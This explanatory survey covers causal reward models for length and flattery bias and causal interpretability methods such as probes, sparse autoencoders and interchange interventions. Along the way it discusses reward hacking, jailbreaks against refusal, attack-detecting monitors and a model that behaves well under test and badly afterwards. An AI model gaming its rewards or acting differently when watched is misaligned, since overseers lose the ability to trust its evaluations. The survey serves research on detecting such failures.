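Accuracy in the first column falls by less than two points, so the problem is hardly visible on the ordinary test. In the second column it falls by almost seven points. Only part of the gap between the columns is due to correlation, because the pairs in the second column were harder even for models trained on uncorrelated features. The problem is realistic, since the correlation between the two features is 0.63 in the full dataset.

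The third assumption fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model might then learn that jargon is good for everyone. To study such cases, Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar used a dataset in which some users judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, the first group wrote ordinary requests and the second tried to provoke harmful answers. An extended version added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other group's pairs of answers, which let them vary how closely prompt type matched the user's goal.

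The paper compared three models, all of which were given the user's goal. The base model took it as an extra input. The second learned one representation of the text and used a separate output for each goal. The third, an adversarial model, added a network that predicted the goal from the representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove information about the type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the type of prompt didn't match the user's goal.

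| Training prompts that match the user's goal | Base | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best as long as the training data included some mismatched prompts. Without any, it did slightly worse than the base model, and all three models performed close to chance. The adversarial architecture used mismatched prompts more efficiently but still needed some in the training data.

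Developers often don't know a user's goal. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. This is close to PabloAMC's idea of specially designed demonstrations. Making such pairs requires changing one feature of a text without changing others, which is easy for a polite opening phrase but hard for completeness or creativity.

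### Rewards for length and flattery

Most other causal work on reward models tries to stop them from rewarding particular features, such as length, flattery or formatting. Training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly, so a small bias in the reward model can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the reward to be counterfactually invariant to such a feature. For length, this means that an answer would get the same reward if it had been longer or shorter but otherwise the same. Checking this directly requires pairs like the editor's, and the researchers point out that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. They therefore settle for a weaker condition, that the rewards be statistically independent of length. They sort the answers into groups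 by length and minimize

preference loss + λ · Σ (difference between the reward distributions of two groups)

where the sum covers all pairs of groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that the method reduced biases related to length, flattery, shortcuts based on concepts, and demographic groups.

The developer has to name the feature in advance, and the method doesn't check whether people value it. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship means what the user believes to be true. They also acknowledge that independence doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance.

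Making rewards independent of length can even be the wrong goal. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate. A model that rewards only accuracy will then give long answers higher rewards on average, even though it does not use length, and the penalty will push it away from the correct rule. A variant of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which should reduce the problem because answers within each group differ less in quality.

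Another approach treats a whole class of features as spurious instead of naming each one. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar describe a method by Liu and colleagues that treats any feature of an answer that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, and adds training examples to remove its influence. This class includes length and much formatting, but it also includes clear grammar and politeness, which people may value whatever the prompt.

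Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, make the most direct attempt to learn the causal features themselves. Their method, CausalRM, splits a language model's representation of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Four pressures shape the split:

- The reward depends only on the causal part.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part contains.
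- A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes whatever allows it to succeed.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

CausalRM correctly predicted preferences between chatbot answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On datasets unlike the training data, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. A model trained with CausalRM's rewards solved 74.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for standard rewards and 72.5% for the best alternative.

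To test for flattery, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training without the added phrases, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 1.7 points for CausalRM, and 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it. Limiting the information may therefore explain much of CausalRM's improvement over the standard model. The test is also rather narrow, since a fixed opening phrase is much simpler than a tendency to agree with the user.

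These are good results, but they don't show that the "causal" part contains the causes of people's preferences. Training sorts information by whether it predicts preferences, and a spurious feature is a problem because it predicts them in the training data. If accuracy and length always coincide, both help to predict the preferred answer. The second network will remove both from the non-causal part, and the reward will depend on whichever is easier to represent. Yang and colleagues also tested for length bias and found that CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with the length of the preferred answers. But as with the careful writers, a constant average is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to ignore length.

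Causal reward models so far mostly correct for known confounders. CausalRM does not need the confounders to be specified in advance, but it has no identifiability theorem, and ordinary preference data lack the interventions that most theorems about latent variables require. At best, it separates one block of useful information from another, without recovering individual values or the causal relations between them. Correcting for known biases is still worthwhile, because length and flattery are common problems and developers can test for them. But it offers little protection against spurious features that nobody has thought of, where a causal model of preferences would be most valuable.

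## Finding causal variables inside trained networks

A reward model or a chatbot is itself a system of causes and effects, and in some ways an ideal one to study. Researchers who have a network's weights know every equation in it. They can record any activation (the number one unit produces for a given input), change it, and see how the output changes. The network has no hidden common causes, and an experiment takes seconds and harms nobody.

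Researchers therefore already have the causal graph of single activations, but they lack the variables that carry meaning. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept such as "this request is harmful" may be spread over many units, as the balloon's height was spread over many pixels. Finding such concepts is a causal representation learning problem, with activations in place of photographs.

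Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal mechanisms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. This matters for safety because, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*, two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently elsewhere. In the CoinRun game, an agent that pursued the coin and one that headed for the end of the level would have earned nearly the same training score. If developers could identify an agent's goal by examining its network, they would not have to wait for a level where the two agents behave differently.

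### Matching claims to Pearl's levels

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often have evidence at one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) but state conclusions at a higher one. Their worked example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, which users try to get around with prompts called jailbreaks.

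| Level | Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Train a classifier to predict refusal from one layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Replace the layer's activations and measure how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
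| Counterfactual | Take one successful jailbreak and find a change of activations that would have led to refusal | This change would have caused refusal in this case | Whether the same change works for other prompts |

A classifier trained on activations is called a probe. A probe can succeed because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. It can also detect information that the model never uses. Probes can identify a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT predicted words almost as well after researchers removed the information these probes relied on.

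Interventions avoid this problem but have their own. Suppose two parts of a network can each trigger a refusal. Researchers could use activation patching to copy one part's activations from a refused prompt into a run on a harmless prompt. The model would then refuse, showing that this part is sufficient. But if they switched the same part off during a harmful prompt, the other part would still trigger the refusal, so the first part isn't necessary and it would be a mistake to call it "the refusal mechanism". If refusal instead needs both parts, switching off either one prevents it, but activating only one doesn't cause it. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda therefore recommend testing in both directions.

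Steering has a similar weakness. Adding a fixed direction to the activations can make the model refuse more often, but it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims about networks largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about activations. In a network, the prompt, the weights and the random seed play the role of the noise terms. Researchers can keep all three fixed and run the network again with one layer changed, which gives the exact counterfactual answer. They can't do this with a patient, because nobody can restore her noise terms and treat her again. Counterfactuals about concepts are still hard to verify in a network. To find out what the model would have done if it had judged a request harmful, researchers must first know which activations make up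 that judgement.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026 to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned each method a level, such as association for a probe and intervention for activation patching. It also assigned each claim a level, based mainly on the claim's wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

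Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than their evidence. The gap was one level for 76 of them, typically because the paper called a patching result "the circuit" for some behaviour. It was two levels for the other 23, typically because the paper took a successful probe to show what a model "encodes". Such claims were as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

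These figures are less reliable than they appear. Seven language models repeated the classification, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method but 0.56 on the level of the claim, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, the share of claims with a gap fell to 41.9%. In the first round of labels, the annotator was less confident about larger gaps, which suggested that they were harder to judge. But agreement on confidence was only 0.11, so this pattern may be specific to one model.

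The treatment of verbs is a bigger problem. Many people in the field use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something, and the paper's own checklist for practitioners lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. On that reading, at least some of the two-level gaps disappear. The researchers did try reclassifying 12 claims whose gap depended only on a conventional verb or the word "the", which lowered the total to 47.0%. They also counted hedged claims, such as "may encode", at full strength.

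"Roughly half" is therefore a fair estimate of how often the wording could mislead a reader who takes it literally. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stress that it does not measure how many findings are wrong. For example, they marked one paper's language as too strong, but several groups have replicated its results.

### Why a sparse autoencoder's features need not be unique

Probes require someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a feature, and for any given input most features have the value 0. Training minimizes

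reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the features)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a network represents politeness and refusal as two perpendicular directions of length 1. In the training text every refusal is polite, though many polite answers are not refusals. A polite refusal has activations (1, 1). With one feature for politeness and another for refusal, both have the value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A "polite refusal" feature, also of length 1 and pointing halfway between the two directions, could replace the refusal feature. With a value of √2, it reproduces the same activations by itself, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. For polite answers that aren't refusals, the penalty is λ either way. Training therefore favors the blended feature, and more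 text of the same kind would not change that. A developer who uses this feature to make the model refuse will also make it more polite.

Sometimes several sets of features fit about equally well, and which set you get depends on the training run. A feature can also be too fine or too coarse for its purpose. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) gives the example of an autoencoder that might split "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". All three make sense to a reader, but someone who wants to intervene on the model's representation of Einstein has to change several features at once.

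A feature can make sense to people without being a causal variable. Researchers often ask a language model to describe what activates a feature, then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that such descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights. A "polite refusal" feature would also pass this test easily, because its description would be accurate.

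Mathematicians have proved guarantees for related methods, but the guarantees hold only if, among other conditions, the directions are nearly perpendicular. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues doubt that this is true in language models, where concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated (*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, 2025).

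### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues get a guarantee by training on pairs of texts. Their sparse shift autoencoder subtracts the activations for one text from those for the other, and explains the difference with as few concept changes as possible. Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out, so the method only has to recover the concepts that vary within pairs. Nobody has to label these concepts or make sure that only one changes at a time. In principle, the pairs can be drawn at random from a dataset.

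The proof assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. If c is the list of concept values and A is an unknown matrix, the activations are Ac, and the difference between two texts is

A · (change in c)

If the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent and the pairs contain enough different changes, perfect reconstruction determines the changes up to a linear map. This map can still mix concepts, for example by rotation, but sparsity rules out such mixing. If two texts differ only in language, the true description of the difference has one nonzero entry, while a description whose variables mix language with tone may have two. With sufficiently varied pairs, every mixed description has more nonzero entries on average than the true one, so the sparsest solution recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

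The pairs are sufficiently varied if, for every concept, the pairs in which it stays the same together include changes in all the others. Many concepts can change at once. With ten concepts, for example, nine can change in every pair, as long as each of the ten stays the same in at least one pair.

The guarantee fails for concepts that always change together. If the pairs that differ in sentiment are the same pairs that differ in topic, the method can't separate the two. It also fails if one concept never changes without the other. For example, some pairs might differ only in politeness, while every pair that differs in refusal also differs in politeness. A "polite refusal" direction then gives descriptions as sparse as the true refusal direction. To rule out the "polite refusal" direction, the data must include pairs in which refusal changes and politeness doesn't, such as a polite refusal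 and an equally polite answer. Accuracy and length in the chatbot comparisons posed the same problem.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. For Gemma, the table gives the correlation between learned features and known concept labels, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe was trained with the labels.

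| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for single words with correlated concepts, the case the theory addresses. It almost disappears for refusal, which matters more for safety, and a probe would do far better if labels were available. The experiments also differed from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires the number of varying concepts, which nobody knows for ordinary text, so the researchers used as many features as the layer has dimensions. They also replaced the count of nonzero entries, which is hard to optimize, with the sum of absolute values.

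One result supports the claim that better-identified directions transfer. Researchers used words for occupations to learn a direction that turns English into French, then applied it to words for household objects. It still worked well, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But even a perfectly identified feature might play no part in the model's answers, and finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

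Goyal and colleagues use a model's behaviour from the start to learn its causal variables. In their example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income occupations its answer depends on gender. The method groups inputs by the model's response and looks for a small set of variables such that, for certain pairs of responses, changing a single variable is necessary and sufficient to change one response into the other. On simulated data, the learned variables had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for similar networks without this constraint. The researchers also applied the method to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify in that case that changing a single variable is sufficient.

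### Testing a whole algorithm by swapping activations

Besides asking whether a network contains a particular concept, researchers may also want to know whether it follows a particular algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea into a practical test, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

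Their main task is a small logic problem. The network receives four items, grouped into two pairs, and must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct answer is "no". One natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches as an intermediate variable, then compares it with the result for the second pair.

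An interchange intervention tests whether the network does this:

- Researchers run the network on A, A, B, C, which they call the base input.
- They also run it on another input, such as D, E, F, F, whose first pair is unequal.
- They copy the activations that supposedly store the result for the first pair from the second run into the first, and let the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now treats both pairs as unequal and outputs "yes". A different second input can rule out the rival hypothesis that the copied activations store the first item itself. If the second input is D, D, E, F, then under the rival hypothesis, copying the activations makes the network compare D with A and output "yes". Under the original hypothesis, the output stays "no" because the first pair is equal in both runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's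 output matches the algorithm's prediction.

The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually don't copy individual activations. In a method called distributed alignment search, they rotate the layer's activations, copy some of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. They train the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

### Many explanations for one network

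A high score would be more convincing if only one algorithm could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is the case in networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions within it.

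This is the equivalence class problem again, in a system where researchers can run any experiment they like. Two explanations that pass the same limited set of tests may make different predictions for inputs outside that set, and those are the inputs people most want explained.

Sutter and colleagues prove something more troubling. They allow any invertible map between activations and variables, not just a rotation, and show that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions:

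- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The main reason is that a layer's activations still contain the whole input. A complicated enough map can decode the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and convert the swapped values into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. In that case, the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

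Such maps can be learned in practice. In the logic task, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

The researchers then had language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it fairly well to small trained models that never learned the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter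 model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In the logic task, every kind of map scored around 50% for an algorithm that stores the first item, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. A high score from a simple map is therefore still informative, and running the same test on an untrained network is a sensible precaution. If the algorithm fits that network too, the map itself is probably computing the algorithm.

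If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network represents in some other way, but if they allow any map, almost everything fits. This resembles the example of the rotated lamp and balloon, where an unrestricted camera made every set of variables equally good.

Linear maps seem a reasonable choice for now. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some concepts need several dimensions. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed clearly nonlinear "onion" representations. The absence of known cases in large models is also weak evidence, because most researchers have looked for linear representations.

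### Is success on practical tasks enough?

Given these difficulties, researchers might stop asking whether an explanation is the true one. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a pragmatic position of this kind in 2025. They want researchers to choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and to judge methods by their results on those tasks. For example, a team that wants to catch harmful requests could judge a monitor by how many previously unseen attacks it catches, regardless of whether its features are sparse or easy to describe.

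This avoids measures such as reconstruction error, which are poor evidence of whether a method has found anything real. It also lets researchers compare an elaborate interpretability method with a simple alternative, which may perform better, as the probes did on refusal.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a monitor might catch every attack in a test only because they all use a certain phrase. They cite a study in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the input distribution changed. In their view, the training data hadn't determined which features would generalize, and identifiability theory would have shown what additional data was needed.

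No result on a proxy extends to new conditions without some assumption, but identifiability theorems rest on assumptions too, and for language models people often can't check them. In the light tunnel, a method with such a theorem did badly when the real data departed from its assumptions. Nobody has yet shown that the theory can predict the failures of interpretability methods, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave that to future work. Until someone does, testing on varied and deliberately difficult proxies is probably the more dependable guide to everyday performance.

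Proxies are weakest in the cases that most worry safety researchers. A model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would pass any proxy that measures only its behaviour, and developers can't build a realistic test for a situation nobody has anticipated. If researchers could establish which variables a model uses, that knowledge would be very useful in these cases.

### From small networks to large ones

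Researchers can apply some of these tools to large models. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024, researchers were extracting sparse autoencoder features from models with billions of parameters. Google researchers have reported successfully using probes to monitor its Gemini models, but warn that probes can fail to generalize. Probes also provide only associations, and studies of whether an explanation is unique or causal have used much smaller networks.

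| Finding | Largest network tested |
|---|---|
| Many explanations fit one network (Méloux and colleagues) | Tiny networks that compute logical functions |
| Nonlinear maps fit untrained networks (Sutter and colleagues) | 410 million parameters |
| Paired texts help to separate concepts (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues) | About 2 billion parameters |
| Differences in behaviour reveal the concepts behind them (Goyal and colleagues) | About 8 billion parameters, with no known correct answer for refusal |

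The negative results are more likely than the positive ones to carry over to larger models. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't depend on model size, and larger networks more easily meet its requirement for enough units. But a method such as the sparse shift autoencoder has to separate more concepts when a model represents more, so it needs data in which all of them vary in enough different combinations.

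### Capabilities as latent variables

People outside an AI company usually can't see the activations of its best models, but they can see benchmark scores, and causal representation learning applies to these as well. An analyst can treat each model's scores as measurements of a few latent capabilities, just as the two sensors in the photographed room measured weighted sums of brightness and height. For example, a score on mathematical word problems might depend on both reading and reasoning. If she could recover the capabilities and the causal arrows between them, she could predict whether training a model to reason better would also make it better at following instructions.

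Scores on most benchmarks rise together, partly because larger models with more training do better at nearly everything. Size and training are therefore common causes, and an analyst who ignores them may infer causal links between capabilities that don't affect each other. Comparing models fine-tuned from the same base model removes much of this influence. Different base models can then serve as environments, but only if the mechanisms that connect the capabilities differ across base models in enough ways.

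Fine-tuning is also an imprecise intervention. Extra training on mathematics may change reasoning, reading and the format of answers at once, and nobody knows everything it directly changes. An inferred graph of capabilities is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Developers can test this hypothesis, unlike those from the opinion surveys, by training a model on one capability and checking whether the others change as the graph predicts.
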